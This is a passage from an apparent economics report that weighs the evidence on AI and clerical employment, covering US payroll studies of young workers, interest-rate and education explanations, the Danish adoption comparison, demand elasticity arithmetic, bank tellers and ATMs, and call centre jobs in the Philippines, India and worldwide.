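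The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The August 2026 version uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers. It counts full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. The sample overrepresents large firms and manufacturers and underrepresents shops and restaurants.

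The team sorts occupations into fifths by β exposure score. The most exposed fifth contains most of the clerical jobs discussed here, including customer service representatives, receptionists, general office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and telemarketers. It also contains chief executives, accountants and software developers, so its results are not specific to clerical work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4 percent.

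The gap in employment growth between the jobs most and least exposed to AI does not seem to be widening when workers of all ages are counted together. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), employment had grown by 1.1 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in the most exposed occupations and by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that the figures for the year to July 2026 were 0.1 and 1.1 percent. Growth had slowed in both groups, but the gap was still about one percentage point.

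### How the 19 percent is built

The results look very different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If each set of occupations had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed set would have ended with 890 and the less exposed set with 1,100. The exposed set is 210 workers short of where equal growth would have put it, and

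210 ÷ 1,100 = 19 percent

Exposed occupations lost about 11 percent of their young workers, and the rest of the 19 percent gap is growth that they missed. The calculation uses the less exposed occupations as a guide to what would have happened in the exposed ones without AI.

The comparison can also count one person twice. A graduate who cannot find an office job and becomes a home health aide lowers the first total and raises the second. If 50 people in the example took this path because of AI, the totals without AI would have been 940 and 1,050, a gap of about 10 percent. Those 50 people would be about 5 percent of the exposed workforce but would account for nearly half of the 19 percent gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but a graduate who never held an office job would not count as having switched.

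Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent, roughly in line with less exposed occupations. This counts against a general collapse in demand for these occupations, which should eventually have hurt older workers too.

Even a large gap among young workers has little effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. This group held roughly 4 percent of all jobs, so the full shortfall is a little under 1 percent of employment.

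The gap comes from hiring, which fell further in the exposed occupations. This fits the employer surveys, in which hiring freezes were far more common than layoffs. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, but departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so they do not explain the gap. Trends in base pay differed little between the groups.

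The way people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. The team used Anthropic's records to measure how much of each occupation's AI use was automation and how much was augmentation. Occupations one standard deviation higher in automation had about 10 percent lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, and the link weakened with age. Augmentation had no clear link to young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern, and it is probably the study's best evidence that AI plays some part.

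### Customer service by age

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll results every month and publishes separate series for a few occupations. In the October 2026 update, the number of customer service representatives had fallen noticeably since November 2022 among those aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, but had grown in all four older groups. Software developers show a similar pattern. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, age makes little difference, and among home health aides the youngest group has grown fastest.

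The growth among older representatives is hard to reconcile with the government's employer survey, which counted 284,000 fewer representatives in May 2025 than three years earlier, a fall of about 10 percent. If a third of representatives were 30 or younger, that group would have had to shrink by about 30 percent to account for the whole fall, even with no growth among older workers. It is more likely that the ADP firms are unusual, since they all survived for at least five years, few are very small, and retailers, which employ many representatives, are underrepresented. The ADP series is therefore more useful for comparing age groups than for measuring the size of the occupation.

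Women hold most clerical jobs, so differences between young men and women also matter. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT came out, compared with 2.5 percent for men. But young women have also done worse in the least exposed fifth, where their employment grew by 1.3 percent a year and men's by 2.7 percent, so most of the difference within each fifth probably has little to do with AI. Young women are at greater risk mainly because they more often work in exposed occupations.

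### Interest rates and timing

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that young workers' employment began to fall too early for AI to have caused it. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but others can check the public dates and job advertisements they use.

In the data from an earlier version of the Stanford study, almost half of the fall in employment among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software in March of that year, and it launched a version with security guarantees for large companies in August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months. Employers across the country are unlikely to have redesigned their customer service around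 such a new product in half a year.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also examined 238 million online job advertisements. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Many of these jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Employment falls some months after employers stop replacing people who leave, so the drop in employment after November 2022 could be the delayed result of a hiring freeze that began in the spring.

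Their explanation for why the young suffered most is partly arithmetic. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size, because it gains as many people from the group below as it loses at the top of its age range. A freeze that affected all ages equally would therefore appear to hit beginners hardest. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel.

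This weakens the claim that AI particularly threatens beginners, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell, since a freeze caused by AI would produce the same numbers. It also makes the lack of a gap among experienced workers less reassuring, because employers could have stopped hiring 40-year-old clerks without much change in how many they employed.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that a similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs depend more equally on new recruits, so ageing should affect both alike.

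The two sides draw opposite conclusions about interest rates from the same 2020 study of how US monetary policy affects different occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. The Stanford team applied the study's estimates to each occupation and found that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Accounting for this sensitivity left the gap almost unchanged. However, the estimates use data from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may understate the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office jobs.

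Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This growth is the more convincing reply to the claim that interest rates caused the gap, because the effect of an interest rate shock should have faded by then.

The Stanford lab now says that other causes probably explain the early losses in exposed occupations. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom seem the better explanation for the losses in 2022 and 2023. AI is a more plausible cause of the later losses, because by then companies had better models and more time to use them.

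### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations was already falling relative to that of less exposed young workers before ChatGPT was released. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* compares their employment with that of young workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations, using a longer sample that starts in 2018. Their relative employment rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020, because office work held up better in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30 points.

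The team argues that the first 13 points of this fall only reversed the pandemic gain, since exposed occupations were back at their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. They then lost another 17 points, which a return to normal would not explain.

However, the fall did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations lost about 5.4 points a year before it (13 points in just under two and a half years) and about 4.7 points a year afterwards (17 points in just over three and a half years). The pandemic correction may have caused the first part of the fall and AI the second, but AI would have had to take over just as the correction ended. A single slower change that began before ChatGPT would also fit. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that they cannot treat the gap as an effect of AI because of the trend before ChatGPT.

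### Education

The table compares employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. A figure of −17.9 means that growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations. Accounting for education shrinks this gap the most.

| Factors taken into account | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
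|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Once education is included, the estimates are consistent with no gap at the 95 percent confidence level. For example, the −9.1 figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling, and then the smaller figures are closer to the truth. Or language models may be best at replacing knowledge that people learn from books, so that accounting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right, partly because exposure and education overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35 percent graduates.

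The education objection is weaker for clerical work. When the team looked only at occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the most exposed ones still shrank while the least exposed grew. The difference also extended to workers up to age 30, which suggests that experience gives less protection to workers without degrees. Most clerical jobs require no degree, so this comparison probably fits them better than the headline figure does.

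Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in the junior share of hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Remote work makes less difference in the ADP data, where the gap also appears among jobs that people cannot easily do from home. Among these, the highly exposed jobs are largely clerical, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist.

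### National surveys and government records

The gap is much smaller in national data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen checked their results against the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, with a margin of error running from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The ADP records gave a gap of 13.2 points for the same period.

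The gap is similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. But in education, health and public administration, young workers' employment grew 24.5 points more in the most exposed occupations according to the survey, and 7.4 points less according to ADP. The boom in medical secretaries may partly explain this difference, since that occupation is also in the most exposed fifth. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights survey responses in 2024. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap doubles to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's figure.

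Some of the difference could come from jobs moving between employers. If a large insurer stops hiring young representatives and a new call centre outside the ADP sample hires them instead, the payroll study would show a loss even though national employment hadn't changed. The 19 percent figure therefore can't reliably be used to estimate national job losses.

In a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, L. C. Tucker used government hiring records to compare industries within each state. Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell in the industries more exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that interest rates played only a limited role. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that, after adjustments, some of the decline in hiring may have begun earlier. The government records cover far more employers than ADP's, but they classify workers by industry rather than occupation, so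 an insurer's customer service representatives and actuaries count as the same kind of worker.

Most studies of workers of all ages find little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found almost no relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the government's monthly household survey. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports higher earnings and little or no change in unemployment in exposed occupations. Dominski and Lee used the same household survey as the Budget Lab but had newer models rescore tasks for AI exposure. They found that rising exposure was associated with lower employment and higher unemployment. These results vary too much with the exposure measure to be a reliable guide to a small effect.

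### Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't

If AI is reducing employment, employers that use it should be cutting more jobs than similar employers that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including customer support specialists and office clerks. They linked the answers to government records of each person's job, hours and earnings.

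The method compares the change in employment at offices that encourage chatbots with the change at similar offices that do not. If an office that encourages them goes from 100 clerks to 97, and a similar office that does not goes from 100 to 96, the estimated effect of encouragement is one extra clerk rather than a loss of three. The comparison removes the effect of anything that hurts both offices equally, such as a rise in interest rates, and of any difference between them that stays the same over time.

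Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect on chatbot users in any of the eleven occupations they studied. Total employment, hiring and departures changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, including among young workers. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and clerical work was one of the most common occupations they moved into.

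Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark as it did in the United States, but the fall was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is the best evidence that something other than AI can produce a pattern like the one in the ADP data.

The Danish results are weak evidence about AI agents that serve customers directly. The survey covered chatbots that workers use as tools, which may save a clerk some time without letting the employer eliminate the job. The records end in December 2024, when AI agents were far less reliable than they are now. The two groups of workplaces were also less different than their labels imply, because about 41 percent of workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or offer training had still used one at work.

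In a US study, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The losses were mostly in occupations exposed to AI, and employers increasingly dropped AI-exposed tasks from their advertisements for junior posts.

The two studies measure adoption differently. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger infer it from job advertisements that ask for generative AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard question how well this captures actual use. A shop that buys a ready-made AI support agent may never post such an advertisement, so this method would miss its use of AI. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may be reorganising for other reasons and would have hired fewer juniors anyway. But it has probably gone further in adopting AI than a firm that only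 encourages staff to use a chatbot. Both results could be right if everyday chatbot use doesn't affect the number of jobs but deeper changes to the work remove some.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared states because ADP's records are anonymous, which kept them from comparing firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not. Among young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most. The drop was smallest where Claude use was lowest. States with heavy AI use probably also have more technology companies and expensive offices, so this is only weak evidence that AI caused the decline.

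### A slow fall in one occupation

Together, these studies make it very unlikely that AI had caused a sudden, economy-wide loss of jobs exposed to it by mid-2026. In June 2026, employment in the most exposed occupations in the ADP sample was still about 4 percent above its November 2022 level, and the losses among young workers were not explained by a rise in departures. The use of chatbots as office tools had no large effect on Danish employment in the first two years. But all of these methods could easily miss a gradual decline in customer service or bookkeeping jobs.

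One problem is that grouping occupations by their exposure to AI can hide job losses in one of them. If customer service representatives made up 5 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth, a 10 percent fall in their number would lower the group's employment by only 0.5 percent. Growth among accountants or managers could completely offset that. Studying one occupation avoids this problem, but the estimates are less precise because there are fewer workers to study.

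Employment trends in an occupation also shift for reasons unrelated to AI. Annual growth in customer service employment slowed by about one percentage point after 2015, years before ChatGPT, so researchers could not confidently attribute another slowdown of that size to AI. Yet a loss of 1 percent a year would eliminate about 26,000 customer service jobs in the first year and roughly 250,000 over a decade, considerably more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to lose for all reasons combined.

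Payroll studies also miss jobs lost at outside contractors. If US banks that install AI agents end their contracts with call centres in Manila, hundreds of people may lose their jobs, but a comparison of payrolls at US banks with and without AI would show no effect.

Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't will become harder as more of them adopt it. The comparison already fails if firms that have not adopted AI stop hiring because they expect it to improve, since their employment then falls too. A more useful study would follow call centres from before they installed AI agents, record the share of contacts the agents resolved, and count outside contractors as well as employees. It would need to start while enough call centres without AI agents remain for comparison.

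## Whether cheaper service raises demand for workers

Optimists about clerical jobs expect demand to grow enough to keep people employed. In their view, AI makes each contact cheaper, so companies and their customers use more of the service, and people handle the extra contacts that AI can't settle. The ten-clerk example used an assumed growth rate for requests. How much growth a lower cost could produce depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 percent.

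### The break-even condition

Suppose people handle every contact at an average cost of *p*. AI then takes over a share *s* of the contacts, and the average cost across all of them falls to *p'*. If *e* is the elasticity and customers receive the whole saving, the number of contacts changes by the factor (*p'*/*p*)^(−*e*). People handle the share 1 − *s* that AI leaves, so the amount of human work changes by the factor

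(1 − *s*) × (*p'*/*p*)^(−*e*)

If AI handles half of customer contacts at a tenth of the human cost, the average cost per contact falls to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55 of its old level. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 in magnitude and prices fall in line with costs, the number of contacts rises by 35 percent. Workers still handle half of these contacts, so their workload is 0.5 × 1.35, or about 0.67 of what it was, and employment falls by about a third.

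Employment stays the same when the factor equals 1, which happens at

*e* = ln(1 − *s*) ÷ ln(*p'*/*p*) = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.55 = 1.16

The table shows the change in human work at other elasticities, again with AI contacts at a tenth of the human cost.

| Elasticity | AI takes 50% of contacts | AI takes 80% of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | −80% |
| 0.5 | −33% | −62% |
| 1 | −9% | −29% |
| 1.5 | +23% | +35% |
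| 2 | +65% | +155% |

The break-even elasticity is above 1 whenever AI costs anything. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend as much on service as before, but some of that money goes to the AI vendor, so less remains to pay workers.

The last figure in the table is not credible, because it would require almost 13 times as many contacts, and few people have that many more questions about something like a phone bill. Demand for most things becomes less elastic as people get enough of them, so an elasticity measured after a small price cut could badly overstate the response to a large one.

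The formula also assumes that AI settles the same share of new contacts as old ones. This probably overstates how much work is left for people. Customers already call about serious problems, so cheaper service mostly attracts small questions they wouldn't otherwise ask, and AI is best at those. If AI settled all the new contacts, human work would fall by half at any elasticity.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports simulations of a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for vacancies. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for about 60 percent of the lost jobs. The rise is 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and indistinguishable from zero at 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in each case, but firms put it into new positions when they can grow and substitute it for existing staff otherwise. The simulations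 differ from the formula in many ways, but they suggest that an elasticity slightly above 1.16 may not be enough to protect jobs.

### Who gets the saving

Savings can raise demand only if they reach the buyer. If the company in the example keeps half of the saving as profit, the price falls to 0.775 of its old level instead of 0.55, and the break-even elasticity rises from 1.16 to 2.7. If it keeps the whole saving, the price does not change, so no elasticity is high enough to break even.

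A more basic difficulty is that customers rarely buy support separately, because its cost is included in the price of a phone contract or a kettle. If support makes up 5 percent of the price of a broadband subscription, cutting its cost by 45 percent lets the company cut the subscription price by 2.25 percent. Even if demand for subscriptions has an elasticity of 2, the company gains less than 5 percent more subscribers and a similar percentage of extra contacts. Human work still falls by about 48 percent, and the effective elasticity of demand for support is less than 0.1.

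Companies may also offer more support when it becomes cheaper. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), which describes ways to assess how an AI product will affect workers, gives the example of a chatbot that replaces support agents. The company might add a "Can I help you?" message for people browsing its website, a service it would never have paid staff to provide. The expected result is little change in the number of human support agents but somewhat higher demand for all types of workers across the company, so the gain from cheaper support might go to a warehouse worker or an engineer.

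Shorter waits are the best reason to expect a larger response in demand. Someone who expects to spend twenty minutes on hold may decide that a small overcharge isn't worth a call. An AI agent that answers at once removes the wait, so contacts could rise a lot even if no price changes. But AI can often settle small overcharges without a worker.

These considerations suggest an elasticity well below 1 for ordinary customer support. It may be higher for sales calls, since a company that barely breaks even on calls at $3 each could make many more at 30 cents. But machines would make those extra calls, so they would create work for people only if people stepped in to close the sale.

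An outsourcing firm that cuts its price for handling customer contacts may win a lot of business, but much of it would come from other call centres. A firm, or even a country, can therefore face very elastic demand while total demand for call centre work barely responds to price. If a firm or country grows after cutting its prices, that may not mean total demand has risen.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

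The best-known evidence that automation can preserve clerical jobs comes from banking. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) describes how American banks first installed automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s and rapidly added more from the mid-1990s. The machines took over common tasks such as dispensing cash and accepting deposits, yet the number of teller jobs did not fall.

Bessen gives two reasons why ATMs did not reduce the number of bank tellers. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to compete for customers, increasing the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Second, the remaining work became more valuable, as tellers spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial services.

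The branch figures alone imply that employment fell slightly rather than staying stable. With 65 percent as many staff per branch and 43 percent more branches, total employment would be about 7 percent lower. This suggests that branch growth offset most of the loss of jobs per branch.

However, ATMs may have caused little of that growth. Hannan and Hanweck studied more than 2,000 local banking markets in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (2008). They found that urban branches shrank from about 20 employees to 13 between 1988 and 2004. These figures count all employees, so they do not show how many tellers a branch needed.

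They found that the number of commercial bank branches rose by 39 percent between 1988 and 2006. But savings associations, similar institutions that traditionally specialised in home loans, lost many branches over the same period, so the combined increase was only 12 percent. A bank that took over a savings association's branch added to the number of bank branches without creating a new place for tellers to work.

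Other changes could easily account for an increase of 12 percent. Between 1988 and 2005, the US population grew by 21 percent and real disposable income by nearly 66 percent. Hannan and Hanweck also found more branches where states had lifted legal limits on opening them. They could not measure technology directly, so ATMs may still have contributed by making small branches more practical. But a rise in demand from higher incomes or new laws doesn't show how demand responds to a lower price.

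Bessen's example of power looms is better evidence for the general argument. During the nineteenth century, the machines removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weavers grew. Since each yard took a fiftieth of the labour, output had to rise more than fiftyfold for jobs to increase. It could rise that much because customers bought cloth directly, competition made producers pass the savings on to them, and most people had few clothes already. Customer support doesn't meet any of these conditions particularly well.

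### Why teller jobs eventually fell

The number of bank branches peaked in 2010 and then declined, with the decline speeding up in about 2015 and again after the pandemic. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) attributes the earlier expansion mainly to deregulation and the later closures mainly to technology. Closures were more common in areas with highly educated residents, who are more likely to bank online. Those residents also visited branches less often, according to mobile phone location data. In the Netherlands, where electronic payments spread faster, the number of branches has fallen by 85 percent.

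David Oks argues in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) that ATMs took over some of the teller's tasks while banks still needed branches, whereas banking apps made visits to the branch unnecessary. An ATM transaction cost 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller, so lower cost alone did not eliminate the job.

Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022, a fall of about half. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a decline of nearly 30 percent since 2010, to more than 340,000 positions. Part-time work probably explains much of the difference, so the smaller decline is the better guide to the number of jobs. Job advertisements for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds, which is consistent with employers shrinking the occupation by not replacing people who leave.

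The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects that teller jobs will fall a further 13 percent, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035. It projects fewer branches, and fewer tellers in each because newer ATMs can issue debit cards and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several locations. Branch growth no longer offsets the effect of machines inside branches, so they now reduce the total number of tellers.

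An AI agent that answers routine calls is like an ATM because it takes over some tasks but leaves the call centre in place. Software that corrects a billing error before the customer notices is more like a banking app. It reduces the number of contacts, so a lower price per contact doesn't protect the jobs.

The ATM story did hold for a long time. Teller employment was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to a Fortune article (2026), so a teller in mid-career in the 1980s had little to fear from the machines. By contrast, the number of customer service representatives in the US government's employer survey began falling within about three years of ChatGPT's release, though language models may not be the cause.

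### The Philippines

The Philippines is a much more recent example that seems to support the optimists. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports figures from the country's contact centre association. Contact centres and related outsourcing firms employed 1.68 million full-time workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024. The wider industry, which also includes information technology services, employed 1.89 million. The association forecasts that contact centre jobs will grow another 2.8 percent in 2026.

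Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, regards this as an example of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased total coal use. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026), Slok argues that companies similarly respond to the lower cost of each customer service contact by paying for more contacts.

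Slok says that Philippine call centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. That total is close to the size of the whole outsourcing industry, not just its call centres. The timing is a bigger problem for the argument, because most of those years came before companies could use language models to serve customers. Doubling in nine years requires growth of about 8 percent a year, but the industry grew by 3.7 percent in 2025. If AI were increasing demand for Filipino workers, growth should have sped up as the technology improved, unless something else was holding it back.

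Slok (2026) also argues that AI job losses should appear first in the Philippines and India, where unemployment is near 5 and 6 percent, below the 2021 level in both countries. But 2021 was a pandemic year, so some fall was likely anyway. A severe slump in call centres could also have little effect on the national rate. The Philippines has roughly 50 million workers, and if a tenth of its outsourcing jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by about 0.4 percentage points.

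A different explanation is that AI makes it easier to move work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. She compared this to earlier research that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 percent. An AI tool that helps a worker in Manila write fluent replies to customers in Ohio could create a job in the Philippines and remove one in the United States. The Philippine figures don't show whether jobs moved there in this way or total demand rose.

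### Revenue and jobs

Philippine contact centre revenue rose by 6.9 percent in 2025, to $33.9 billion, while employment rose by about 4 percent. Revenue per worker therefore grew by roughly 3 percent. AI could be letting each worker handle more contacts, but ordinary price increases could produce the same increase.

Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, describes a widening gap between revenue and employment growth across the outsourcing industry. Revenue growth exceeded job growth by 1 percentage point in 2023, by 0.6 points in 2025 and by 1.7 points in the forecast for 2026. These figures show a slowdown in hiring more clearly than a steadily widening gap.

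Ammachchi also reports that clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours worked. If a bank pays a fixed price for each resolved complaint, the outsourcing firm keeps any savings from AI until the two sides negotiate a new contract, so the bank has no reason to buy more service in the meantime.

In July 2026, the Philippine outsourcing association cut its forecast for employment in 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. At the lower end, the industry would employ about 2 percent fewer people in 2028 than in 2025. JC Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the cut partly corrects an ambitious target. Reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year, while the top of the new range requires about 4 percent, close to the growth rate in 2025.

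Punongbayan also points out that rising employment does not show that AI has displaced nobody. Firms can cut some positions while adding others, and they might have hired more without AI. Just one more year of growth at 8 percent would have brought the industry's employment to about 80,000 above its actual level at the end of 2025. AI is one possible cause of this shortfall. Another is that American clients may be postponing expansion because of US proposals to discourage offshore call centres. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that this threat worries Philippine executives.

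Well before the new forecast, two-thirds of the Philippines' digital service exporters said they were actively implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen a shift in the structure of their jobs, according to World Bank findings in Manila Bulletin (2025). Employment can rise even with adoption on this scale, but the findings don't show what will happen when the same firms have AI agents handle entire customer contacts.

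### India

India's outsourcing industry is larger, but its call centres are harder to track. Outsource Accelerator, summarising a television report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, says the industry employs 6 million people and accounts for 7 percent of GDP. It also reports sharply lower hiring at Indian IT companies and layoffs at Oracle and Tata Consultancy Services. These companies do a lot of software and IT work, so their cuts are weak evidence about customer service.

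The same summary gives a forecast that AI will affect roughly 1 million outsourcing jobs in India and the Philippines by 2030. Even if all of those jobs were eliminated, the loss would be about an eighth of the two countries' 8 million outsourcing jobs over four years, or around 3 percent a year. Employers could probably make most of those cuts by not replacing workers who leave. A larger estimate, that 2 to 3 million workers face disruption, does not separate people who lose their jobs from people whose tasks change.

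Workers' accounts give some idea of which jobs AI affects first. Hiru News carried a version of the report in which a worker named Ponce described an AI assistant that solves clients' problems before they reach a live agent, "leaving us with no tasks to work on". He had heard of job losses, especially in chat support. This is plausible, since AI could handle written chats reliably before it could handle phone calls. The account of Bengaluru is instead about AI that writes code.

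India's unemployment rate is an even poorer guide to outsourcing job losses than the Philippine rate. India has a labour force of roughly 600 million, and the outsourcing industry employs about 1 percent of it. Losing half a million of those jobs would raise the unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### The global headcount

A worldwide count of jobs is a better test of the Jevons argument than a national one, because moving a job from one country to another doesn't change the total. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak.

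In Revelio Labs' 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline is still slow, at about 2 percent a year since the peak, compared with 3.4 percent a year for customer service representatives in the US employer survey between 2022 and 2025.

The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Wages help explain why it began there. Filipino call centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, according to Rogelberg, while the US average is about $2,866. If a contact costs $12 in the United States and $4 in the Philippines, an AI agent that handles it for $1 saves $11 in the United States and $3 in the Philippines. An employer therefore has more reason to automate the American job, or to move it abroad, than to automate the Philippine one.

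The timing of the fall is weak evidence that AI caused it, but Revelio Labs also compares call centres with other office work. In middle-income countries, call centre headcount grew in line with other office and administrative jobs before ChatGPT was released. Since then it has stalled or declined, while other white-collar work has kept growing. A general economic slowdown would probably have hurt both, but a cause specific to call centres other than AI, such as better self-service websites or American pressure against offshoring, could also explain the difference.

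Call centre operators expect AI to reduce their costs. Revelio Labs notes that TP, one of the largest, wants to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and that the head of TaskUs, a competitor of TP, said AI agents could lower support costs by 25 to 50 percent. If customers received price cuts that large, a market with elastic demand should eventually start growing again.

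Among call-centre workers in the middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8 percent go into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The better-paid occupations are still growing, so the problem is whether these workers can get the jobs as well as how many jobs there are. The figures exclude people who stop working, so they overstate how well people who leave call centres do overall.

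### How Philippine jobs can grow while the world total falls

Suppose the world has 10 million call centre workers, 4 million of them in rich countries. If rich countries lose 15 percent of their jobs and other countries gain 1 percent, the total falls by 5.4 percent. Call centre employment in the Philippines could grow faster than 1 percent if it shrank in other offshore locations. Jamaica appears to be one of those locations, since Sharma (2026), in *QA*, covers the country's plan to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs.

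Work moving out of the United States could account for a good part of the Philippine increase. About 75 percent of the Philippine industry's clients are American, according to Manila Bulletin. If the same share of the 60,000 jobs added in 2025 served American customers, 45,000 of them did. The US employer survey recorded a loss of 130,180 customer service representative jobs in the year to May 2025. Even if all 45,000 jobs had moved from the United States, they would account for only about a third of that loss.

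The two sources also count different workers. Revelio Labs measures call centre jobs. The Philippine association's total covers contact centres and business process management, which includes finance, accounting, human resources and content moderation. If an outsourcing company dismissed 100 phone agents and hired 120 accounting staff, the first measure would fall and the second would rise.

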